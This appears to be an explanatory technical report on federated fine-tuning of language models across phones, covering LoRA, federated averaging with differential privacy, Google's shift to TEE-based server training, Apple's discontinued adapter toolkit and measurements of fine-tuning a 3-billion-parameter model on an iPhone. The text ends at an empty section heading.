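# Federated fine-tuning of AI models on fleets of consumer devices

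## What is federated fine-tuning, and what happens in one round?

Federated fine-tuning adapts an already trained AI model by training it on many people's devices and combining the results. A server called the coordinator sends the model to a group of phones or computers. Each device trains the model briefly on its owner's data and returns only the resulting change to the model. The coordinator averages these changes, applies the average to the shared model and starts the next round with another group.

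Federated fine-tuning is a form of federated learning, which Google researchers proposed in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore et al., 2016). They had phone keyboards and photo apps in mind. What people type and photograph would make good training data, but much of it is private, and there is a lot to upload. A year later, Google announced that it was testing the method in Gboard, its Android keyboard (McMahan and Ramage, *Federated Learning*, 2017).

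### What training changes in a model

A neural network is a large collection of numbers, called weights, that set how strongly each part of the network influences the next. When someone uses a finished model, the device uses the weights to turn an input into an output. This process is called inference, and it does not change the weights.

During training, the program measures how far the model's output is from the desired one. It then works backward through the network to compute the gradient, which shows whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, and how quickly. It moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, then repeats with the next batch of examples. A base model has already been trained this way on a very large body of data. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples chosen for a particular use.

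The backward pass is the main reason training needs more memory than inference. During inference, a device can discard a layer's intermediate results once the next layer has used them, but in training it has to keep them until the backward pass returns to that layer. Each trained weight also needs a gradient and two values that the optimizer, which sets the size of each step, carries from one step to the next. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann, 2026) therefore counts three extra values per trained weight. At 16 bits per value, a model with three billion weights takes 6 GB, and the extra values bring the total to 24 GB, not counting intermediate results.

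Fine-tuning on small hardware usually avoids most of this by leaving the original weights alone. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA* (short for low-rank adaptation), proposed keeping each weight matrix W frozen and adding the product of two thin matrices to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The shared dimension r, called the rank, is much smaller than d or k. Training adjusts only B and A, which together form the adapter. B starts at zero, so BA is also zero and the model initially behaves as it did before. After training, a developer can permanently add BA to W so that the model runs at its original speed.

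Full fine-tuning of a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix adjusts about 4.2 million numbers. At rank 8, B and A hold 16,384 numbers each, or 32,768 together, which is 128 times fewer. A device sending its changes over a home connection therefore uploads 64 KB for that matrix instead of 8 MB. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 TB to 350 GB and the size of a saved fine-tuned version from 350 GB to 35 MB.

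LoRA saves much less arithmetic than memory, because every training step still runs the input forward through the frozen weights and passes the gradient back through them to reach earlier layers. Geyko and colleagues put the reduction in arithmetic at about a third.

### One round of federated averaging

The standard procedure for combining the work of many devices is federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in their 2016 paper. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google ran it on Android phones.

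A phone is eligible to take part only while it is idle, charging and connected to an unmetered network such as home Wi-Fi, and it stops if any of these conditions ends. Participation therefore varies with the time of day. In a mostly American population, four times as many phones took part at the busiest hour as at the quietest. Eligible phones check in with the coordinator, sometimes tens of thousands within one time window. The coordinator typically selects a few hundred for the round and tells the others when to try again.

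Each selected phone downloads the current model and a plan that specifies which stored examples to use, how to group them and how many passes to make. In fine-tuning with LoRA, if the base model is already on the phone, only the adapter needs to be sent. The phone trains the model, then computes its update by subtracting the weights it received from the weights it ended with.

Each device takes many training steps before reporting because communication is slow. If it sent a single gradient and waited for the next version of the model, training would require a very large number of rounds. McMahan and colleagues reduced the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 by having devices train longer between reports. Averaging the separately trained models works because all the devices in a round start from the same model. When the same researchers trained two digit-recognition networks from different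 random starting points and averaged their weights, the averaged network performed badly. When the two networks shared a starting point, the average did better on the full training set than either network.

If the coordinator is to offer a formal privacy guarantee, the phone also clips its update before sending it. The phone treats the update as a vector and computes its length (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). If the length exceeds a fixed limit C, the phone scales every entry down by the same factor so that the length equals C. This preserves the relative sizes of the changes while limiting how much any one phone can contribute.

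The phones then upload their updates. Between 6% and 10% of phones drop out on average, so the coordinator in Google's system selected 130 phones for every 100 updates it needed and closed the round once it had enough. Among nearly 1.5 million training sessions that Bonawitz and colleagues recorded, 75% delivered an update in time, 22% finished training but reported too late, and 2% were interrupted. Most of the wasted work comes from the deliberate surplus, since only 100 of every 130 phones, or 77%, were needed, which is close to the 75% that delivered in time. If too few phones report, the coordinator abandons the round and leaves the model unchanged.

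The coordinator now takes a weighted average. Let wₜ be the weights at the start of round t, Δₖ the update from device k, nₖ the number of training examples on that device and n the total across the cohort, meaning the devices whose updates count in this round. The new weights are:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + Σₖ (nₖ / n) Δₖ

Suppose three phones hold 10, 30 and 60 examples, and one weight of the shared model is 0.500. Local training changes this weight by +0.10 on the first phone, −0.02 on the second and +0.04 on the third. The average change, weighted by number of examples, is 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.3 × (−0.02) + 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.028, so the shared weight becomes 0.528. The first phone's change was the largest, but it contributed only 0.010 to the average because that phone holds a tenth of the examples.

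Privacy requirements change this last step. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a version run on Google's keyboard in which every clipped update counts equally, regardless of how much data produced it. An equal average would have moved the weight in the example to 0.540. The coordinator also adds random noise to the sum of the updates before dividing by the number of phones. For the British English next-word model, the clipping limit was 5 and the noise had a standard deviation of 35, seven times the limit. Dividing by 6,500 phones reduces that standard deviation to about 0.005 for each weight in the average.

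Large cohorts make it possible to add more noise for privacy while keeping similar accuracy. Xu and colleagues found similar accuracy in a run with 500 phones per round and a noise multiplier of 0.54 and a run with 6,500 phones per round and a multiplier of 7. Both numbers were about thirteen times larger in the second run, so the noise in the average was about the same, but the noise covering any one person's contribution was about thirteen times larger.

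The result is the new shared model, and the next round begins from it. Google typically ran several thousand rounds before testing and releasing a keyboard model.

### What an update reveals, and how to hide it

An update can reveal what was in a person's messages or photos, even though it contains neither. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives a simple example. A next-word model commonly has at least one weight for each word in its vocabulary, and training changes that weight only if the person typed the word. Anyone who can read the update can therefore list the words that person typed. For similar reasons, the European Union's *Tech Dispatch Federated Learning* (2025) warns against assuming that the exchanged data are anonymous.

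Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that lets the coordinator compute the sum of the updates without seeing any individual update. In its simplest form, each pair of phones shares a list of random numbers. One phone adds these numbers to its update, and the other subtracts them from its own. Every upload then looks random, but the random numbers cancel when the coordinator adds the uploads.

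Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a result, here the trained model, can depend on any one person's data. Clipping limits how much a single update can contribute, and the added noise hides the contribution that remains.

The privacy budget, usually written ε, sets how strict that limit is. Including or leaving out one person's data can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, which is about 2.7 when ε is 1. Practical systems add a very small allowance for exceptions. A smaller budget means more noise, more privacy and less accuracy, according to presentation slides from NIST, the US standards agency.

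Secure aggregation and differential privacy address different risks. The sum from secure aggregation may still reveal something about a person with unusual data. Differential privacy alone does not stop a coordinator from reading individual updates before adding the noise.

### Two definitions of federated learning

Federated learning, as defined in 2016 and 2017, keeps the training data on the device. The device computes an update and sends only that update. In 2019 a group of researchers widened the definition to include participants other than phones, but still required raw data to stay local.

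Google's researchers dropped that condition in 2024. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues) defines federated learning as a setting where many parties solve a machine learning problem together, coordinated by a service provider. Under this definition, a complete system lets the parties keep full control over their data, the programs allowed to use it, and how those programs anonymize what they release. The definition rests on four privacy principles: users should have transparency and control, each part of the system should have access to as little data as possible, released results should reveal nothing unique to an individual, and outsiders should be able to verify all of these claims.

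The change was made partly for practical reasons. Outsiders could do little to check what the coordinator's servers did with the updates. It was difficult to coordinate phones with different hardware, software versions and hours of availability, and the phones' limited memory and computing power had become the main obstacle to larger models. According to Daly and colleagues, federated systems at that time could reliably train only models with millions of parameters, while large language models had billions.

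The choice of definition affects what counts as federated. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents Google's newest system under the 2024 definition. The system uploads encrypted training data to protected server hardware and does the training there, so it would not count as federated under the 2016 definition. Both definitions require a coordinating service, many separate data holders and no readable central pool of data, but only the 2024 definition allows training on the server.

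### Four arrangements that are easy to confuse

A phone can train a per-user adapter on one person's history and keep it on that phone, with no coordinator and no averaging. In the experiments of Geyko and colleagues, a server first trains an adapter on records from many users to teach the model the task, and the phone then trains a second adapter on its owner's records alone. A million phones doing this would produce a million slightly different models, while the shared base model would remain unchanged.

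The round described above pools updates from consumer devices. Each device belongs to a private individual and holds a small amount of data, and the coordinator sends the combined result back to every device. One person's messages can therefore very slightly influence the model on everybody's phone.

Federated training among institutions uses the same idea with a few large participants. Hospitals have used it to train models on patient records, and banks have used it to build fraud detection systems. Each institution holds a lot of data and usually has far more computing power than a phone, so limits on memory, battery and connection time matter much less.

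Training over the internet on volunteers' graphics cards, unlike federated fine-tuning, aims to pool computing power and does not use the participants' private data. Pluralis, a company that develops such methods, trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters on more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards around the world. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* explains that some of these projects split the model between machines, so that a card with little memory can contribute. In ordinary federated averaging, each phone has to hold the whole model. Internet training can also use data-center hardware. Covenant-72B, a language model covered in Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026), was trained by about 20 participants, each running eight of Nvidia's B200 data-center chips.

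Federated fine-tuning pools updates from consumer devices into a single changed model that goes out to every user. The training runs on inference-grade devices, which people bought to use finished models and which have less memory, cooling and bandwidth than training hardware. The central server may do little more than send files and add up numbers. This matters for oversight because millions of such devices might be able to modify a model outside any data center that a regulator oversees.

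## Which models have companies trained on people's phones, and why is Google moving the work to servers?

Google, Apple and Meta have built systems that train models on their customers' devices. Google has published the most detail. Its keyboard models from 2023 had between 2.4 million and 6.4 million parameters (the weights that training adjusts), while the language models that now run on phones have billions. In 2026 Google reported that it had begun to train keyboard models on its own servers, using encrypted data that phones upload.

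### Google's keyboard models

In 2018, a year after the first tests in Gboard, Google's researchers published the design of a next-word model. Xu and colleagues were still using that design in 2023. The model is a recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. It has a single layer of 670 artificial neurons and represents each word as a list of 96 numbers.

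Vocabulary accounts for most of the model's size. With 10,000 words the model has 2.4 million parameters, and with 30,000 words it has 6.4 million. The model stores 96 numbers for reading each word and another 96 for suggesting it, so 30,000 words take up about 5.8 million parameters. That leaves about 600,000 for the part that combines words into a prediction.

In Gboard, next-word prediction suggests a word as soon as the person finishes the previous one, and Smart Compose uses the same model to suggest longer phrases. A separate model, with the larger vocabulary, reorders the candidate words while the person is still typing. *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (McMahan and Thakurta, 2022) lists other uses of federated learning: suggesting emoji, discovering words missing from the keyboard's vocabulary, detecting the phrase "Hey Google" and suggesting replies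 in Google Messages.

Google's early keyboard models had no formal privacy guarantee. In 2020 Google began clipping updates and adding noise when it trained the Spanish model for Spain, but it could not yet prove a meaningful limit on what the model revealed. The standard proof of a strong guarantee assumes that the coordinator picks phones uniformly at random, but Google's coordinator can only choose from the phones that are available. A newer algorithm, DP-FTRL, does not require random selection. For the same amount of noise, its guarantee is stronger when each phone joins fewer rounds and more rounds pass between its contributions.

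Google used this algorithm to train a new Spanish model in 2022, with a privacy budget ε of 8.9. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, describe it as the first production neural network trained directly on user data for which anyone had announced a formal privacy guarantee. The budget is loose, since it formally allows one person's data to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to about 7,300. Xu and Zhang call a budget of 10 reasonable for machine learning and a budget of 1 strong. They also cite audits suggesting that trained models may reveal less than this worst case.

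By 2023 Google had launched more than twenty language models for its keyboard, Gboard, with formal privacy guarantees. It now requires such a guarantee for every new Gboard language model trained on user data. Google first trained each model on public web text and then fine-tuned it on phones. Starting with public text reduced the federated training needed by about 1,000 rounds, which allowed stronger privacy.

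In Germany, Britain, France, Italy and Portugal, Gboard's phone-trained models replaced older ones that predicted the next word from counts of short word sequences. In live tests, Xu and colleagues found that the share of predictions matching what people went on to type rose by 7.7% to 12.5%. In the United States, Brazil and India, Gboard already used neural networks without a formal privacy guarantee, and the new private models did about as well.

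The number of available phones limits how private a model can be. Xu and colleagues estimated that 830,000 phones could help train the model for Portugal. At 6,500 phones per round, training could run for about 128 rounds before any phone had to contribute again. Brazil had 16.6 million phones, enough for about 2,550 rounds. The privacy budgets were measured in zCDP, another scale on which smaller means stronger privacy. Portugal's budget was about four times as large as Brazil's, even though its model trained for 530 rounds and Brazil's for 3,600.

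By February 2024, Xu and Zhang had counted more than 30 models in at least seven languages and 15 countries, with ε between 0.994 and 13.69 (a lower ε means stronger privacy). Google reached 0.994 for Brazilian Portuguese by combining updates from more than 12,000 phones in each of 2,000 rounds over 14 days and letting each phone join at most twice. This required at least 12 million phones.

### Apple and Meta

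Apple's researchers described a federated system for consumer devices in 2021. According to Daly and colleagues, it led to models that Siri uses for personalized speech recognition and to models for QuickType, the keyboard on Apple's devices. In *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application* (2025), Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues trained a model that selects an app for the user. They tested it in simulations and by training on devices, and found that federated training could improve the model's accuracy as people's habits changed.

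Apple also uses federated analytics, a related method that returns statistics about the data on people's devices instead of a trained model. Apple used it in Photos to learn which scenes count as iconic.

In Meta's system, Papaya, each phone trains when it is ready rather than in fixed rounds. The phone uploads its result, and the coordinator weights the update and adds it to the shared model. Meta's servers combine the updates inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a processor that hides data from the machine's operator and can prove which program it runs.

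Papaya removes much of the waiting, but phones still compute the gradients, so the model must be small enough for a phone to train.

Searches of research papers and news reports found no production system from 2025 or 2026 that trains a language model with a billion or more parameters on users' phones. In research, Geyko and colleagues fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter model on a smartphone, and *EdgeFlowerTune* (2026) evaluates federated fine-tuning of language models under the constraints of such devices.

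### Why Google moved the training

In 2024 Daly and colleagues estimated that phones' hardware and network connections limit training on them, in practice, to models of about 10 to 20 million parameters. Adapters could raise that limit, but Daly and colleagues judged that models with billions of parameters would still be too large.

Scheduling also caused problems. While the coordinator waited to fill or close a round, phones sat idle and some dropped out. Small changes in the number of available phones could therefore have large effects on training, or none at all. Because rounds also failed in normal operation, engineers could not easily tell whether a failure came from a software fault or an ordinary shortage of phones.

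Shared rounds even interfered with experiments. Engineers normally compare two settings by splitting the phones into two groups and assuming that neither group affects the other. That assumption fails when phones from both groups wait for the same round to fill.

Google also wanted outsiders to be able to check its servers. In the old system, a determined phone owner could inspect the software on the device but had to trust that Google's server added the promised noise.

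Google's researchers had been considering TEEs for several years. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) suggested that TEEs might play a larger role in keyboard features built on generative AI, and *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) set out the architecture. Google first used the approach for statistics. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (2025) describes how Gboard finds words missing from its vocabulary. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025), published later that year, describes using the approach to learn how people use generative AI features on their devices. On October 2, 2026, Daly and colleagues announced that it could now train models.

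### How the new system trains a model

An engineer first writes the whole training procedure as a Python program, including the steps that protect privacy. Google puts the program's text into an access policy, along with digital fingerprints of the software allowed to run it, and publishes the policy in a public log, where anyone can read the program.

An available phone selects and prepares examples from its owner's data, but does no training. It then requests an encryption key from a key service, which runs on a group of TEEs. Before using the key, the phone checks that the public log lists both the key service's software and the access policy. Finally, it encrypts the examples, ties them to that policy and uploads them.

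The encrypted examples stay in storage until training is due to start. A server TEE then proves to the key service which software it is running, and the key service releases the decryption keys only if that software matches the policy attached to the data. The keys expire after a set time, which the key service enforces on a best-effort basis. For example, if the keys last 30 days and collecting the data takes six, 24 days remain for training.

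One TEE, called the root, runs the published program and divides the work among other TEEs, called workers. The root checks each worker's software before sending it anything, and the root and workers communicate over an encrypted channel. Training still uses rounds with fixed-size cohorts, but each cohort now consists of stored uploads. Phones therefore don't have to be available when their data is used, and the program can assign uploads to rounds in advance.

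Only results that the program releases can leave the TEEs in readable form. In a training run, the program releases only versions of the model to which it has added noise. Because the program is public, an auditor can check that it adds enough noise. Google can still keep secret some settings and some of the processing of each user's data by loading them while the program runs. The auditor can see how the program uses them, which should be enough to confirm that they do not weaken the privacy guarantee.

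Recovering from a computer failure takes care, because repeating a round could weaken privacy. Daly and colleagues give the example of a program that saves its progress after every round and releases a model every ten rounds. If the root fails during round 206, a replacement can resume from the progress saved after any of rounds 200 to 205. It cannot resume from an earlier round, because it would release the model for round 200 again with fresh noise. An observer who compared the two versions would learn more about the underlying data than from either one alone.

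The company running the system can still see which uploads the program uses in each round, but not what they contain. Hiding that choice would strengthen the provable privacy guarantee without adding more noise, so Daly and colleagues list it as future work.

### What changed for the Japanese and English models

The clearest figures on participation come from a Japanese language model that Google trained on both systems. On the old one, training took 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with 6,500 phones in each cohort. During that time, 35.5 million phones were available to the servers, but only 8.5 million (24%) contributed. Another 20.5 million received no work, and 6.5 million received work but never finished it.

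The phones that contributed were not a random sample, because the coordinator was more likely to pick a phone that was often available or one that was available when few others were. A person who charged a phone every night at home was therefore more likely to influence the keyboard than someone who charged it briefly at work.

On the new system, Google collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. Preparing an upload takes much less work than training, so phones rarely failed partway through. Most of the available phones that sent nothing had no suitable data. Training again consisted of 3,000 rounds with 6,500 contributions each, or 19.5 million in total. Each participating phone supplied an average of 2.3 contributions on the old system, while the new system needed to use nearly every upload only once.

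Spreading the contributions more evenly also improves privacy. For one English model, the old system allowed a phone to contribute again after six days. The new system had 11.8 million uploads, enough for about 1,800 rounds without reusing one. It therefore needed much less noise for the same number of rounds and the same privacy budget.

| English model after 5,000 rounds | Old system | New system |
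|---|---|---|
| Most rounds that any one phone's data entered | 8 | 3 |
| Fewest rounds between two uses of the same phone's data | 561 | 1,822 |
| Noise multiplier needed for a zCDP budget of 0.232 | 9.54 | 5.16 |

Google then tested English models from the new system with Gboard users, with 3.5 million devices in each arm of the experiment. The best model had a zCDP budget of 0.215, about a third of the production model's 0.641. Training took three weeks, compared with two months for the production model. People typed at about the same speed with both models and corrected their words about as often.

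The threefold improvement in zCDP corresponds to cutting the more familiar ε by somewhat less than half. Among the models Xu and colleagues reported in 2023, a zCDP budget of 0.89 corresponded to an ε of 9.01, and a budget of 0.32 to an ε of 5.13. The new system made training faster and more private, but in this test it did not make the keyboard noticeably better to use.

Google has so far used its server-based system only for models with up to 10 million parameters, a size phones could already handle. The experiments ran on as few as 14 machines. Daly and colleagues expect that much larger models may need trusted execution environments with graphics processors, and that the connection between the root and the workers could become a bottleneck.

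Google already runs far larger models inside TEEs when no training is involved. Slides that USENIX published in 2026 describe production systems in which Gemma 3, a Google language model with four billion parameters, analyzes up to about 100,000 inputs at a time on ordinary processors. That model is 400 times the size of the largest one Google has trained this way. According to the slides, speed and memory make it difficult to go beyond 20 billion parameters. Training models that large would be even harder.

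The move also changes where a regulator would look, because phones now supply data while machines Google controls do the computation that updates the model. But a run on 14 machines is tiny by the standards of AI data centers, so its size alone would hardly draw attention.

### The weaknesses of protected hardware

The new system's privacy depends on its TEEs. In 2024, Daly and colleagues warned that a bug in a TEE, or a side channel, could expose private data even if everything else worked as intended. A side channel is an indirect source of information, such as how long a computation takes or which parts of memory it uses. In a 2026 paper, they acknowledged that current TEEs have known limitations and cited a study from the same year on side channels in protected virtual machines. Google Research likewise said the privacy of its word-discovery system was "subject to the correctness of"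 the TEEs built into processors from AMD, Intel and others.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, is skeptical of the wider move toward server TEEs. Apple, Google and Meta all use TEEs or similar technology to run AI features that are too demanding for a phone. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) question whether such technology protects private messages. They are less concerned about features that run entirely on the device.

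Google replies that outsiders can now check far more than before. They can read the training program and the TEE software, rebuild that software from source, and confirm that it matches the fingerprints in the public log. Keys expire, and the program adds noise before it releases a model. These measures protect against an operator who wants to run a different program or keep the data indefinitely. They protect much less against someone who can break the hardware, because noise in the finished model does not hide examples that leak during training.

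Whether the new system is better for users depends on what it is compared with. Of the more than twenty models that Google reported in 2023, only two used secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server. For the rest, people had to trust Google not to look at their updates. The new system replaces much of that trust with trust in chipmakers and in the people who inspect the published code. But a successful attack could do more damage, because the servers now hold the training examples themselves, and text that someone typed reveals more than an update computed from it.

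### Synthetic data and Apple's foundation models

A company can also improve its models without using its customers' data. One option is to train them on synthetic data, which is text written by a large language model. A keyboard developer could use a large language model to write messages that resemble what people type on their phones, then train the small keyboard model on those messages without involving any phones.

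In 2024, Daly and colleagues at Google wrote that early keyboard experiments relying on large models could not yet compete with private training on user data. They also cited early evidence that good data from the right setting can help a smaller model catch up with a larger one. So what people type is still valuable, even to a company with excellent language models.

The two approaches can be combined. Google has begun to explore other uses for its new TEE system, and Daly and colleagues mention generating synthetic data as one possibility. A program inside the TEEs could use private examples to produce artificial ones, with differential privacy limiting how much the artificial examples reveal about any one person. Engineers could then use ordinary hardware to train a model of any size on them.

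Apple keeps its customers' data out of its largest models. In June 2026, it announced five new foundation models, the general-purpose models behind its AI features, developed with Google. Two of them, with three billion and 20 billion parameters, run on Apple's devices. The device keeps the larger one in flash storage and loads only the parts needed for a request, between one and four billion parameters at a time.

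Apple trained its foundation models on public, licensed and open-source data, data from dedicated studies, and synthetic data. The first stage of training ran on cloud TPUs, Google's specialized AI chips. Apple says it does not use its users' private personal data or user interactions to train these models. That statement covers the foundation models, so it does not contradict Apple's federated training for speech recognition, the keyboard and app selection. But it does mean that the largest models on Apple's devices were already trained when they reached those devices.

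### The end of Apple's adapter toolkit

For a time, outside developers could adapt the language model built into Apple's devices. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* describes a toolkit for training a LoRA adapter for that model and shipping it with an app. Apple suggested training on 100 to 1,000 examples for a simple task and at least 5,000 for a complex one. Each adapter was about 160 MB.

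Training an adapter with the toolkit required a Mac with at least 32 GB of memory or a Linux machine with graphics processors, not a phone. The developer supplied the examples, and everyone who used the app received the same adapter, so the toolkit was never a federated system. But it did provide one part that federated fine-tuning requires, a supported way to load a newly trained adapter into the model already on people's devices.

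Adapters were also a burden to maintain. Each one worked only with the version of the base model it was trained for, so developers had to retrain it whenever a system update changed the base model. Phones would likewise have to retrain a federated adapter after each such update.

Version 26.0.0 of the toolkit was the last, and it does not work with version 27 of Apple's operating systems. A developer asked for an update in June 2026 in *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, and was told that Apple stopped supporting adapters in version 27. In another thread, *Download link broken for Foundation Models Adaptor Training Toolkit*, an Apple engineer said the toolkit was deprecated and recommended a new framework, Core AI.

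Apple's *Core AI* documentation describes a framework for running developers' own models inside their apps. For training and fine-tuning, Apple's *Machine Learning* guide instead points to MLX, an open-source library that can spread the work across several Macs. Apple has also made it easier for apps to use other models. On version 27, its Foundation Models framework defines a common interface for language models, which Core AI models can also use (Mattt, 2026, *AnyLanguageModel 1.0*).

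Developers can still fine-tune an open model on a Mac and include it in an app, but they have lost the supported way to add their own adapter to Apple's built-in model. Apple is probably the only company that could pool updates from millions of iPhones into an adapter for that model. An outside developer would need to supply a separate base model, persuade people to download it, and train it within the phone's memory and battery limits for apps.

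## How large a model can one phone fine-tune, and at what cost?

An iPhone 17 Pro can fine-tune a language model with three billion parameters within Apple's limits for apps. Geyko and colleagues were the first to measure complete training runs at that size on a phone. Earlier work had either timed single training steps of models that large or trained models of about one billion parameters.

The phone trained a per-user adapter for SmolLM3-3B, an open model, to predict how many stars a person would give a product from the text of their review. The adapter had rank 8 and covered two weight matrices in each of the model's 36 blocks, which process the text one after another. The phone trained on one past review at a time and went through the person's whole history three times. A phone in a federated round does the same kind of computation before it uploads anything, so each training step would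 require about the same resources.

### Fitting the model into memory

Full fine-tuning of a model this size would take more than 24 GB of memory. The iPhone has 12 GB, and iOS terminates an app that uses more than about 6 GB, a limit that itself requires special permission. Without that permission, iOS ended training once examples reached 750 tokens (the word pieces a model reads).

LoRA removes nearly all of the 18 GB that gradients and optimizer values would take, because the adapter has a fraction of a percent as many parameters as the model.

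Quantization shrinks the remaining 6 GB of weights to about a quarter of that size. The phone stores each weight as a 4-bit whole number, which has only 16 possible values. Each group of 64 neighboring weights shares a scale and an offset, which convert the whole numbers back into approximations of the original weights.

Gradient checkpointing reduces the number of intermediate results the phone has to store. During the forward pass, the phone keeps only the input to each block and discards everything computed inside it. The phone recomputes the discarded values when the backward pass reaches that block, which lowers training speed by 15% to 23%.

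With LoRA and 4-bit weights but no checkpointing, training memory peaked at 4.7 GB on 256-token examples, and iOS terminated training at 512 tokens. Checkpointing lowered the 256-token peak to 2.4 GB and allowed 1,024-token examples at 4.1 GB. That length covered 92% of the records in the histories that Geyko and colleagues used.

They also tried coarser checkpoints, which keep the input to every Kth block. At 1,024 tokens, peak memory closely followed this formula:

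M = 3.61 GB + (36 / K) × 8.1 MB + K × 282 MB

With a checkpoint every K blocks, the phone stores 36/K block inputs of 8.1 MB each. During the backward pass, it also holds the intermediate results of K blocks, at 282 MB per block. Total memory use is about 4.2 GB with a checkpoint at every block and about 5.4 GB with one at every sixth block. For a checkpoint at every ninth block, the formula gives 6.2 GB, and iOS terminated that run.

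A larger model leaves little memory for the text. Even with all three techniques, the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B peaked at 5.6 GB on examples of 256 tokens, and iOS terminated the run at 512 tokens. Only 0.3% of the records fit into 256 tokens, partly because each example also quoted up to four of the person's earlier reviews. The model therefore could not learn from these histories on this phone. Single chat messages would be short enough, but Geyko and colleagues measured only the larger model's memory use and did not train a complete adapter.

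### Why a small adapter is still expensive to train

The adapter is tiny and takes up little of the phone's training time. In a 3.55-second training step on 250 tokens, the adapter's multiplications and the update to its weights took 0.15 seconds, or about 4%. The other 96% went to the frozen base model, which still has to be run forward and backward in every step.

A larger adapter therefore adds little training time. Raising the rank from 8 to 32 quadrupled the adapter's size but slowed training by only 8% to 10%. The position of the adapters affects training time much more, because the backward pass can stop at the earliest block that has one. When Geyko and colleagues put adapters only in the last 18 of the 36 blocks, a training step on 512 tokens took 40% less time. Peak memory fell by no more than 6%, since the whole frozen model still had to be in memory.

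The backward pass was also slower than expected, taking 3.5 to 4.2 times as long as the forward pass on examples of 250 tokens or more. With checkpointing, it should take about twice as long, because the phone recomputes each block once and passes the gradient through it once.

The cause was in MLX, the open-source Apple library that ran the training. MLX contains many kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on the graphics processor. The forward and backward passes multiply by the same weights but read them in different directions, so a model with 4-bit weights needs a separate kernel for each pass.

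To see why, take a layer that turns an input X into an output Y = XW. Each weight is w = s × q + β, where q is the stored 4-bit number and s and β are the scale and offset shared by a group of 64 weights in the same column of W. In the forward pass, each output is a sum down one column, so the kernel can add up 64 products of inputs and q values and multiply the total by s once. The backward pass computes the gradient for X by summing along a row, where every weight belongs to a different group and has its own scale. A fast kernel can still save work by scaling the incoming gradient once per group and reusing the result for all 64 rows, but it has to unpack the 4-bit numbers in a different order and divide up the work differently from the forward kernel.

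MLX contained a fast kernel for the backward direction, but the library never called it. Training used a slower general-purpose kernel, which left the graphics processor's specialized matrix units idle. The fast kernel also read the stored weights and scales from the wrong places, and for some matrix sizes it read and wrote beyond the end of the data. These faults went unnoticed because no training program or test had ever run the kernel.

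Geyko and colleagues repaired it, and MLX has used the repaired version by default since release 0.32.3. Training one complete adapter then took 1.74 hours instead of 2.55 and used a third less energy. The training error followed almost the same path as before, so the speedup did not worsen the result. After the repair, the backward pass took about twice as long as the forward pass, as expected from the arithmetic. The frozen model still accounted for 93% of each step.

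Other software has the same gap. In August 2026, Geyko and colleagues examined the source code of ten other runtimes, the programs that execute models on a device. Only ExecuTorch had a fast backward kernel for low-bit weights, added that July. Three runtimes, including the widely used llama.cpp, first convert the weights back to ordinary decimal numbers. On the iPhone, a similar conversion made the backward pass 12% to 44% slower than the repaired kernel and used 1.1 to 1.5 GB more memory. The other six, including Apple's Core ML and Google's LiteRT, could not train through quantized weights.

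These runtimes were built for inference, which never needs a backward pass. A phone maker could add the missing kernels in a software update.

### What a complete run costs

From a cold start, the iPhone processed 166 tokens per second, but it soon slowed down. Half of the slowdown came within about six minutes, and the speed had almost settled after 32 to 38 minutes. In the five complete runs on a charger, it settled at 83 to 89 tokens per second and did not recover. This is probably because the processor reaches its temperature limit and iOS lowers its clock speed to keep it there. A measurement taken in the first few minutes therefore overstates the speed of a long run by about a factor of two.

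A run takes about 0.01 seconds and 0.04 joules per token, so an app could estimate the total time and energy from the token count before starting. The number of records is a less reliable predictor, because some people write longer reviews. One history of 448 records took longer to train on than another of 550.

The shortest of the five histories had 405 records. On battery power, training on it took 1.74 hours and used 47% of a full charge. Geyko and colleagues repeated three of the histories on battery, starting one of them from two different charge levels:

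| Records in the history | Charge at the start | Hours | Energy used | Training steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405 | 85% | 1.74 | 26.2 kJ | 1,215 of 1,215 |
| 550 | 85% | 3.01 | 43.9 kJ | 1,590 of 1,650 |
| 550 | 100% | 3.07 | 44.4 kJ | 1,650 of 1,650 |
| 987 | 100% | 3.63 | 51.6 kJ | 1,640 of 2,961 |

In two of the four runs, the battery ran out before the adapter was finished. A full charge is enough to train on about 1.3 million tokens. With the phone on a charger, training on the 987-record history finished in about seven and a quarter hours, roughly a night's sleep.

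The energy figures are approximate because they come from the phone's battery gauge, which moves in steps of 5%. They also exclude the 0.26 watts the phone draws when idle with the screen on. All the measurements come from one phone, but the timings seem repeatable, since three plugged-in runs of the 405-record history differed by less than 5%.

These are also unusually heavy users. In a separate test, Geyko and colleagues trained 100 adapters on the phone, each to tag movies the way one person would. Half of these people had 36 records or fewer, and the median training time was three minutes.

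A federated round would probably look more like those short runs, with each phone training for a few minutes and then uploading its update. A cold iPhone should process at least 45,000 tokens in its first six minutes, more than it could in six minutes later in a long run.

### Why pauses do not help

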